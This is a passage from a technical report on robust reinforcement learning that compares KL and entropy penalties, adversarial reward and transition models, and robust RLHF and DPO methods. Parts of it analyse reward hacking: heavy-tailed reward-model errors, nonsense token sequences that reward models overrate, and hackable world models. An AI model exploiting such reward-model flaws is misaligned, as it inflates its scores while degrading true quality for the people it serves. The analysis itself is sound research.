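|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |

Both robust planners computed the same values when they evaluated a policy, as the theory predicts. The theory also requires a weak adversary, which means α_P must be below about 0.001 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states.

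They then trained agents by trial and error. In one task, a simulated rover crosses a ten-by-ten grid where the shorter path has a greater risk of hitting a rock. When they made the rover's movements more random after training, the twice-regularized agent performed about as well as an agent trained by solving the worst case, and better than an ordinary one. They also trained neural networks on three standard control tasks with five random seeds, then changed physical properties such as gravity. The twice-regularized agents again did about as well as the conventional robust ones. Both were more robust than ordinary agents, except when the mass of the pole changed in a balancing task, where all three did equally well.

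These learning results are weaker evidence than they seem. The experiments limit the adversary separately for each action, which removes the norm of π_s from the penalty. They also use a single α_r and a single α_P for the whole task, so the method subtracts the same amount, α_r + γα_P‖v‖, from every reward. In a task that never ends, this can't change which policy is best. It also can't in two of the three control tasks, where every step before the goal gives −1 and the best policy already finishes soonest. With the rover, a penalty on every step would, if anything, favor the short, risky path. The agents probably became more robust through some effect on training that the theory of worst-case transitions doesn't explain.

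### A lower bound for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine tried to get protection against wrong dynamics from an entropy bonus alone. Their theorem requires every reward to be positive, and it applies to an agent that trains on a pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a)

T is the number of steps, and H is the entropy of the next state, which is large when the outcome of an action is hard to predict. Let J be the agent's entropy-regularized return on r̄ under the original dynamics. According to the theorem, the agent's return on r is at least T exp(J) under every kernel in a certain set.

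The proof also converts dynamics into rewards. It takes the logarithm of the total reward and rewrites the average under the new kernel m as an average under the original kernel P, weighted by ratios of m to P. Moving the logarithm inside the average can only lower the result, and it turns each ratio into an added term, log m − log P, which works like a reward that the adversary controls. The earlier duality for rewards then gives the entropy bonus.

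The bound needs a correction, because the proof drops the adversary's budget, ε, when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty. Suppose there is one step, one action, a reward of 1 and four equally likely next states. The agent gets 1 whatever the dynamics are, but J is log 4, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least 4. Eysenbach and Levine's formula for the budget gives ε = log 4, and the corrected bound, T exp(J − ε), is 1. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* keeps the budget in its bound for changed dynamics. For a fixed budget, the correction doesn't affect which policy has the best bound. But it weakens the advice to use a larger entropy bonus to cover more kernels, because the larger budget also lowers the guarantee.

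The set of kernels is unusual too. To measure how far m is from P, Eysenbach and Levine add up the ratio P/m over all actions and next states without weighting them by probability, so the distance depends on the size of the state space. In their example with normally distributed noise, the adversary must increase the noise before it can shift the average next state. They acknowledge that an entropy bonus may give no robustness to more standard sets, including those defined by KL divergence.

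Much of the caution comes from the pessimistic reward. A's bad payoff of 0 has no logarithm, so this example uses 0.1 instead. On the original payoffs, an agent with an entropy bonus takes A 63% of the time. On the pessimistic reward, A's average is −0.46 and B's is 0.41, leaving out the transition entropy, which is the same for both, and the agent takes A only 30% of the time. The logarithm causes this shift toward the safe action by penalizing spread, which the entropy bonus alone does not do.

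### Why random agents got past the obstacle

The experiments look better than the theorem. Besides the pushing task with an added obstacle, described earlier, Eysenbach and Levine ran several tests in which the world changed after training:

- They changed the masses of simulated robots and compared the entropy bonus with two methods designed for robustness, using five random seeds and 30 test episodes for each. With a large bonus, the agents did at least as well as those methods.
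- They moved the puck in the middle of the pushing task. Only the agents with the largest bonus coped with big displacements.
- In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst position of the hole within a given distance. Agents with and without the bonus succeeded almost every time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

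The agents in these tests trained on the tasks' usual rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover their performance on those rewards. The results also don't contradict Derman and colleagues' claim that a policy penalty accounts only for reward uncertainty. That claim is about what the penalty guarantees for every reward function and every allowed error, and a policy can do well after a particular change without such a guarantee.

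Eysenbach and Levine attribute this to the agents having learned many routes to the goal. Suppose there are five equally good routes and an obstacle blocks one of them. An agent that divides its attempts equally among them succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that always takes the same route never succeeds if the obstacle is on that route and always succeeds otherwise. If the obstacle's position is random, both agents average 80%. Using several routes helps against an opponent who sees the policy and blocks the favorite route. The pushing task was close to this case, because the obstacle stood roughly between the puck and the goal. Randomness can also help an agent that gets stuck, because it may try something else at the next step.

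If this explanation is right, spreading visits over many places should help more than randomizing each action. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests this by adding a bonus for visiting varied states. The researchers trained agents on an empty eight-by-eight grid and on the pushing task, in each case using the strongest bonus that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. They tested the agents over 200 episodes with each of 25 seeds. When a large wall blocked part of the grid or the puck's direct path, agents with the bonus for varied states did clearly better than agents with only a bonus for random actions. When many small obstacles were scattered across the grid, both bonuses helped, and the one for random actions had a slight edge.

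This supports the explanation, with two qualifications. The agents with the state bonus also had some bonus for random actions, which kept their training stable. The benefit also depended on how many trial runs the program used to estimate the variety of states. It could disappear with only a few runs, because an agent judged on a single run can score well by taking the same long detour every time.

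Some tasks have no alternative routes. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study control problems in which only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments. They trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a path. A standard algorithm with an entropy bonus learned quickly under simplified dynamics. It always failed under realistic dynamics, where a standard algorithm outside the maximum-entropy family succeeded.

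Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that more training wouldn't solve this. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to −1. An agent that picks the right actions should enter the good state, but there it has to give up most of its randomness. In the bad state it can act completely at random and collect the full bonus for randomness. With a bonus coefficient of 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, so the agent enters the bad state even after it has learned everything about the problem. This is a serious objection to using randomness as general insurance against a wrong model, because a wrong model does the most harm in tasks with little margin for error.

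Random agents may also cope with change for other reasons. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control chaotic systems and added noise to their observations. Policies trained with an entropy bonus were more robust to the noise, and measures of the learned policy's complexity helped predict by how much. A less complex policy may react less to small disturbances, an explanation that involves neither alternative routes nor an adversary who changes rewards.

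### When the agent chooses the transitions

In *KL control*, the reference policy and the reference model are the same distribution. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing an action that leads to them. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without a penalty, the agent would move to the best state with certainty. The penalty is the KL divergence between the transition probabilities the agent chooses and the *passive dynamics*, which describe what the system does when left alone. The passive dynamics are both a claim about the world, like p0, and the behavior from which the penalty is measured, like π0.

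*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) writes the solution as the passive dynamics multiplied by the exponential of the negative costs and then rescaled. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) adds that when the passive dynamics are uniform, the problem becomes one of maximizing entropy.

Suppose an agent could set the probability of A's good state, with passive dynamics of 50/50 and β = 1. It would choose 98.2%, which gives an average payoff of 3.928 and a penalty of 0.603, or 3.325 net. The convex conjugate again gives an adversary who changes payoffs, lowering the good state's from 4 to 3.325 and raising the bad state's from 0 to 3.325. The Hansen–Sargent adversary would instead move the good state's probability to 1.8%. The two adversaries therefore act differently even when π0 and p0 are the same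 distribution.

An error about the passive dynamics does become a kind of reward error here. If the good state's passive probability is really 30%, the agent still reaches that state 98.2% of the time, because it controls the transition. But the true penalty is 1.099, which is 0.496 more than the agent planned for. The effect is the same as cutting the good state's reward by log(0.5/0.3) = 0.511 and raising the bad state's by 0.336. These changes lie outside the KL feasible set, because the average of exp(Δr) under the 50/50 passive dynamics is 1.19, above the limit of 1, where Δr is the amount subtracted from each state's reward. Every such error lies outside the set at β = 1, because that average equals 1 plus a chi-squared divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

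The guarantee of 3.325 holds only if the penalty is used just to choose the policy and isn't actually subtracted from the agent's reward. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* associates departures from the passive dynamics with energy use. If the agent really loses 0.603 to control and then receives the adversary's payoffs, it is left with 3.325 − 0.603 = 2.722. A penalty that represents a real loss therefore can't also serve as a reserve against reward errors.

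KL control also assumes a great deal of control over transitions. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) notes that for discrete problems the method applies only if the controls can produce any transition probabilities. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* includes this assumption in its problem definition. A rover whose wheels sometimes slip can choose where to steer but can't choose how often it slips. If its designer uses the KL control formula anyway, the rover will plan as if it could slip less often whenever slipping leads to worse outcomes, which is the optimistic error described earlier.

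## Choosing a penalty for the uncertainty at hand

A designer who knows what might be wrong can avoid most of these conversions by penalizing changes to that quantity directly. This takes five steps:

1. Name the quantity in doubt. "The model may be wrong" is too vague. "The price tool may return old prices" concerns a probability, and "the raters may overrate confident answers" concerns a reward.
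2. Find the evidence that bears on it, such as logs of the tool's replies or a second round of ratings.
3. Put the divergence on that quantity, measured from the best current estimate.
4. Derive the adversary and check that its feasible set contains the error from step 1.
5. Run a case in which the intended protection and a likely substitute would lead to different behavior.

A reviewer can work backward from the penalty in a published method by deriving its adversary and looking for evidence that the adversary's feasible set includes the errors people are worried about.

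The size of a penalty is often easier to choose as a limit than as a weight, because data can suggest a limit. Andam and colleagues, who study tampered inputs, treat robust training as a constrained problem and let training adjust the weight along with the policy. They show that existing methods are the special case in which the weight stays fixed.

### Separate parameters for actions and beliefs

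A planner can penalize distortions of the policy and of the world model at the same time. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, represent a decision as a tree and give each node s its own inverse temperature, written here as β(s). The value of a node is

F(s) = (1/β(s)) log Σ q(x|s) exp(β(s)[r(x|s) + F(sx)])

where q(x|s) is the reference probability of branch x, r(x|s) is the reward for taking it, and F(sx) is the value of the node it leads to. As before, β(s) is positive at the agent's own choices, close to zero at chance events whose probabilities the agent trusts, and equal to −1/θ at those whose probabilities it distrusts.

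It matters a great deal which node gets the negative value. Take Ellsberg's two urns again, with a prize of 1 for drawing a black ball. Under the reference model, all 101 possible mixtures in the unknown urn are equally likely. At θ = 1 the urns have these values:

| What the agent distrusts | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The contents of the unknown urn | 0.500 | 0.458 |
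| The draw from either urn | 0.380 | 0.419 |

An agent that distrusts the urns' contents shows the usual preference for the known urn. If the designer instead applies the same θ to the draw, the agent prefers the unknown urn, because an adversary who controls only the draw can do little when an urn is nearly all one color, as the unknown urn might be. Both planners have a KL penalty on probabilities and could pass for robust, so this is a good test case for the fifth step.

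The table assumes that the agent bets before the adversary chooses the contents. Ortega and colleagues put the adversary's choice first in their tree. Taken literally, that order lets the agent's bet depend on contents it can't see.

Behavior alone doesn't reveal the values of β(s). Ortega and colleagues show that changing them to any other nonzero values, and adjusting the rewards to match, can leave the agent's choices and the value of the tree the same. In the two-action example, an agent with β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 1.5 takes A 62.2% of the time and has an objective value of 1.781. An agent with β = −1 and rewards of 1.562 and 2.062 has the same choice probabilities and objective value, but it favors the action with the lower reward. The designer therefore has to decide what each node represents before fitting any parameters.

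Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use two parameters for problems with many steps. Their agent has a belief about which transition model w is correct, and the adversary may distort this belief. With θ and β as before, their Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a))

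Q(s, a) = −θ log E_w[exp(−G_w(s, a)/θ)]

G_w(s, a) = Σ P_w(s′|s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here G_w is the value of an action if model w is correct, and E_w averages over the agent's belief. The parameter θ determines how far the adversary can shift belief toward models in which the action does badly, and β determines how far the policy can move from π0. When both are very large, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian planner. When β is large and θ is near zero, it plans for the worst model it considers possible. Grau-Moya and colleagues also allow the opposite sign for θ, which makes the agent optimistic about unknown transitions. They prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution if the rewards are bounded.

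To solve the two-action example with both parameters at work, suppose the agent begins with no idea how likely the good state is and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It then updates on past observations. B is worth 1.5 throughout, and θ = 1:

| Evidence about the good state | Value of A | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.405 | 47.6% | 27.8% |
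| 5 good and 5 bad outcomes | 1.848 | 58.6% | 97.0% |
| 50 good and 50 bad outcomes | 1.981 | 61.8% | 99.2% |
| Known to have probability 50% | 2.000 | 62.2% | 99.3% |

A's average payoff is 2 in every row, so the belief adversary accounts for all the differences in A's value. With no evidence, the adversary lowers A's value below B's, and a larger β then moves the agent toward B. Ten observations are enough to reverse this. The effect of the policy penalty doesn't fade with evidence as the adversary's does, and at β = 1 the agent takes B more than a third of the time even when it knows the probability exactly.

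Hansen and Sargent's criterion, in which the adversary instead distorts the probability of the next state, gives A a value of 0.675 in every row when p0 is 50/50. The designer would have to raise θ by hand as data came in. That version makes sense for someone who thinks the future may differ from the past, but Grau-Moya and colleagues' version suits an agent that just hasn't seen enough data.

They tested their planner on a grid where the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for an ordinary step. Some tiles push the agent in an unknown direction. When the belief parameter θ was 0.0025, a very pessimistic setting, the agent avoided these tiles. With an optimistic setting of the same size, it went through them. When the policy parameter β was 3, the agent moved so randomly that it chose wide corridors, where a stray step wouldn't drop it into a hole. At β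 = 11 it could use the shorter, narrow ones. A stronger policy penalty (lower β) made the agent allow for its own random moves, but only the belief parameter made it avoid the unknown tiles.

In another experiment, the agent learned about the tiles over 300 steps. A smaller β led to more exploration but sometimes to lower rewards in the long run. Optimism about unknown tiles also led to exploration, and in principle it doesn't lower rewards permanently, because data eventually remove the uncertainty. But early on, optimistic agents sometimes stuck with bad plans.

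### What may be wrong when fine-tuning a language model

When a language model writes a single reply, each action adds a token to the text, so the model knows exactly where every action leads. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat RLHF this way, with deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the finished text. The remaining doubts concern the reward model, the preference data behind it and the mix of prompts. A model that uses tools also has to allow for what the tools send back. The procedure then gives:

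| What may be wrong | Evidence | Where to put the divergence | A case that would expose a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of an answer | New ratings of that kind of answer | Distribution of possible rewards | A flaw that every reward model overrates |
| Preference labels | Several people's labels for one pair | Probability of each preference | Wrong labels on a single topic |
| Mix of prompts | Logs of real use | Distribution of prompts | A test set weighted toward a neglected group |
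| Tool replies | Calls whose right answer is known | Distribution of replies | The same average payoff with a wider spread |

The usual KL penalty does not penalize any of these quantities. It corresponds to a reward adversary, but as shown earlier, that adversary allows only small errors on common answers. A designer who is worried about something else needs another penalty, possibly alongside the KL penalty.

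### Reward models that disagree

The predominant way to measure uncertainty about a learned reward, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train an ensemble of reward models and see how far they disagree. The paper also describes single models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer. That variance mostly represents noise in people's judgments, which more data won't remove, whereas disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a lack of data. The two measures therefore require different evidence in the second step.

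*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* connects three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. It applies the multiplier formula, −θ log E[exp(−r/θ)], to the possible rewards of each answer, whose probabilities the adversary controls. The formula approaches the ensemble's mean as θ grows and its lowest score as θ shrinks toward zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly the mean minus 1/(2θ) times the variance, a rule practitioners were already using with a hand-tuned coefficient.

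The choice among these rules matters most when a few members notice a problem that the others miss. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −1:

| θ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.393 | 1.393 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.680 |
| 0.25 | −0.598 | −1.480 |

At θ = 1 the variance rule is too lenient, and at θ = 0.25 it gives a score lower than any member's, which no weighting of the ten members could produce. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* still recommends the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is also hard to estimate, and with five members the typical error is about 71%.

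None of these rules helps if all the reward models make the same mistake. If all ten give a flattering answer 2 when it deserves −1, the variance is zero and the adversary cannot lower the score, because it can only reweight the rewards the models assign. Models trained on the same comparisons may well share such errors. The test in the table therefore uses a flaw that every reward model overrates.

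Staying closer to the reference policy doesn't reliably make up for this. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own outputs, with rewards from an ensemble of three reward models. More conservative initial training, which keeps a policy nearer its reference, amplified reward hacking in the later stage. The failure arose from answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. This is only one kind of failure, but a policy penalty is supposed to prevent it.

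A designer may also care more about missing a better answer than about the worst possible reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. In one version, the adversary may change the rewards of the answers to a prompt by a total of δ, and it can maximize regret by applying the whole change to a single answer. In the two-action example with δ = 1, the best policy takes A 75% of the time. Raising A's reward by 1 then causes a regret of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and raising B's by 1 causes the same regret, 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. This agent randomizes without any reference policy. If δ is 0.5 or less, no error can make B the better action, and the agent always takes A.

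### When a few answers are wildly overrated

A reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference is hardly any better. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

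In the proof, the policy raises the probability of a reward above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. That adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for t above 1. With c = 10, the average reward rises from 1.5 to more than 16. For comparison, suppose the probability is exp(−t), in which case the average rises from 1 to 11:

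| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 | 11.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 | 16.12 |

The same problem appears in the feasible set of the adversary derived earlier, which requires E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1. If the reward model's overrating is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive β, so strengthening the KL penalty cannot bring such an error into the set.

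Lighter-tailed errors help but aren't enough. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded, then weakening the penalty can make the best policy's true quality as high as one likes. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one of their counterexamples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the errors average zero at every level of quality, but they occur only in answers of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher rewards then yields answers no better than average.

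They also tested real reward models, scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of them. The scores for the chat model's text looked approximately normal, though one of the random samples was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so they found no low-divergence exploit of this reward model like the one in the proof. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them.

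Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, defined for an order α above 1 as

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_π0[(π/π0)^α]

It approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. It therefore connects the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalties and the quantilizer's cap. The order determines which reward errors the limit can handle. If D_α is at most ε and p = α/(α − 1), Hölder's inequality gives

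E_π[Δr] ≤ exp(ε/p) × (E_π0[|Δr|^p])^(1/p)

The adversary may therefore choose any error function whose average p-th power under π0 stays within a budget. The budget limits the mean square at α = 2 and, as for the quantilizer, the mean when α is very large. In the heavy-tailed example, powers below 3 have finite averages, so any α above 1.5 prevents the exploit. The designer should choose α based on the heaviest tail that seems plausible.

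Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^c) for some positive c, up to scale. The same result covers *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it also has the quantilizer's guarantee with q = 1/n.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up to 1,500 steps on scores from a small reward model. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model not used in training scored the language model's responses to 128 held-out prompts. To create heavy tails, the researchers raised the magnitude of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders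 2 to 10, they typically rose and leveled off.

The second experiment left the scores unaltered. The policy searched for token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored abnormally high, some of which were nonsense as text. With a KL penalty, that model's scores kept rising while an independent reward model's scores began to fall. With penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two models' scores leveled off together.

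These results support the theory, though the comparison is biased toward the Rényi penalty. All the runs used a coefficient of 1, and the Rényi divergence of a policy is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the higher orders also constrained the policy more. A fairer test would tune the coefficient separately for each order. The evaluation also used a stronger reward model instead of human judges, and that model may have errors of its own.

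### Changing the preferences or the prompts

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It inverts the softmax formula to write the reward of an answer as (1/β) log(π/π0), up to a constant that cancels within each pair. Researchers have built several robust versions, whose adversaries change different parts of the data.

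The adversary in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) changes only the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The argument for this choice is that the designer controls how prompts and answers enter the dataset, so uncertainty about them shrinks as the data grow, whereas human preferences stay noisy. Changing these probabilities indirectly changes the reward. Rewards of 2 for answer A and 1.5 for answer B imply that people prefer A 62.2% of the time. If the adversary lowers this by ten percentage points, the implied reward gap falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

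*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers changes in the distribution of prompts. Its version of DPO lets an adversary replace the training distribution with any other within a fixed total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose 90% of the training prompts are routine and 10% are medical, and a policy earns an average reward of 2 on routine prompts and 0 on medical ones, for an overall average of 1.8. If the distance limit is 0.2, the adversary can raise the medical share to 30%, which lowers the average to 1.4. The rewards stay fixed and the probabilities of situations change, so this is model ambiguity in the sense used throughout this report, even though each reply has a known effect on the text.

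The case for ignoring prompts is convincing for errors from a small sample but not for changes after release, because more prompts from the same pool don't show what a new group of users will ask. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise addresses shifts in the preference distribution between training and use. It contrasts its approach with an earlier method that divides the data into groups and optimizes for the worst weighting of them. That method can give a neglected group more weight, but it doesn't cover shifts within a group.

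*TPO* (2026) adds changes within groups. An adversary first chooses the worst preference probabilities for each prompt and pair of answers, then the worst distribution of prompts. Each choice has its own limit, so a designer can allow large changes in the prompts and small ones in the preferences, or the reverse. This follows the third step of the procedure more closely than a single limit on the whole dataset, which would let the adversary use all of the allowed change on whichever part does the most harm.

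### Agents that use tools

An agent that calls a search engine or a database no longer knows where its actions lead. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that tools may return incomplete, outdated or wrong results, and that these errors often spread through the agent's later decisions. If each call fails independently 1% of the time, a task with twenty calls has an 82% chance of no failures, compared with 12% if each call fails 10% of the time.

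A KL penalty on the policy is the same for a given policy whether the tools' replies are reliable or erratic, even if the designer applies it to the whole transcript. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the tools' replies. The reference policy uses the same tools, so the reply probabilities cancel in the ratio and only the action probabilities remain. The spread test from the comparison with Hansen and Sargent would expose the penalty's insensitivity to the tools' reliability.

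A designer who worries about tool replies should therefore put a separate divergence on them, as in the two-parameter planner. Suppose a call fails 10% of the time in the logs, a failure is worth 0, and θ = 1. The adversary raises the failure rate to 23% if success is worth 1, and to 86% if success is worth 4. The agent is therefore more careful about calls where success is worth more.

Current training methods mostly add failures at a fixed rate instead. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model. The model handled low failure rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and did clearly worse on every measure. The agent could easily recognize these failures because it received a message that the tool was unavailable. A tool that returns an outdated price gives no such message, so the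 experiment reveals little about the errors an agent is most likely to act on. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that another recent method trained on disturbed observations, actions and rewards but not on failed tool responses, which it tested only afterward, with a single failure at the first call.

Simulated tools are cheaper for training, but the simulator is another model that may be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares this problem with reward hacking. A substitute reward is unhackable if no policy change that improves it makes the true reward worse. When the agent has finitely many policies, there is nearly always an unhackable reward that differs meaningfully from the true one. The paper found no such guarantee for world models, so a designer who has checked the reward carefully still needs to compare the simulator's responses with those of the real tools.
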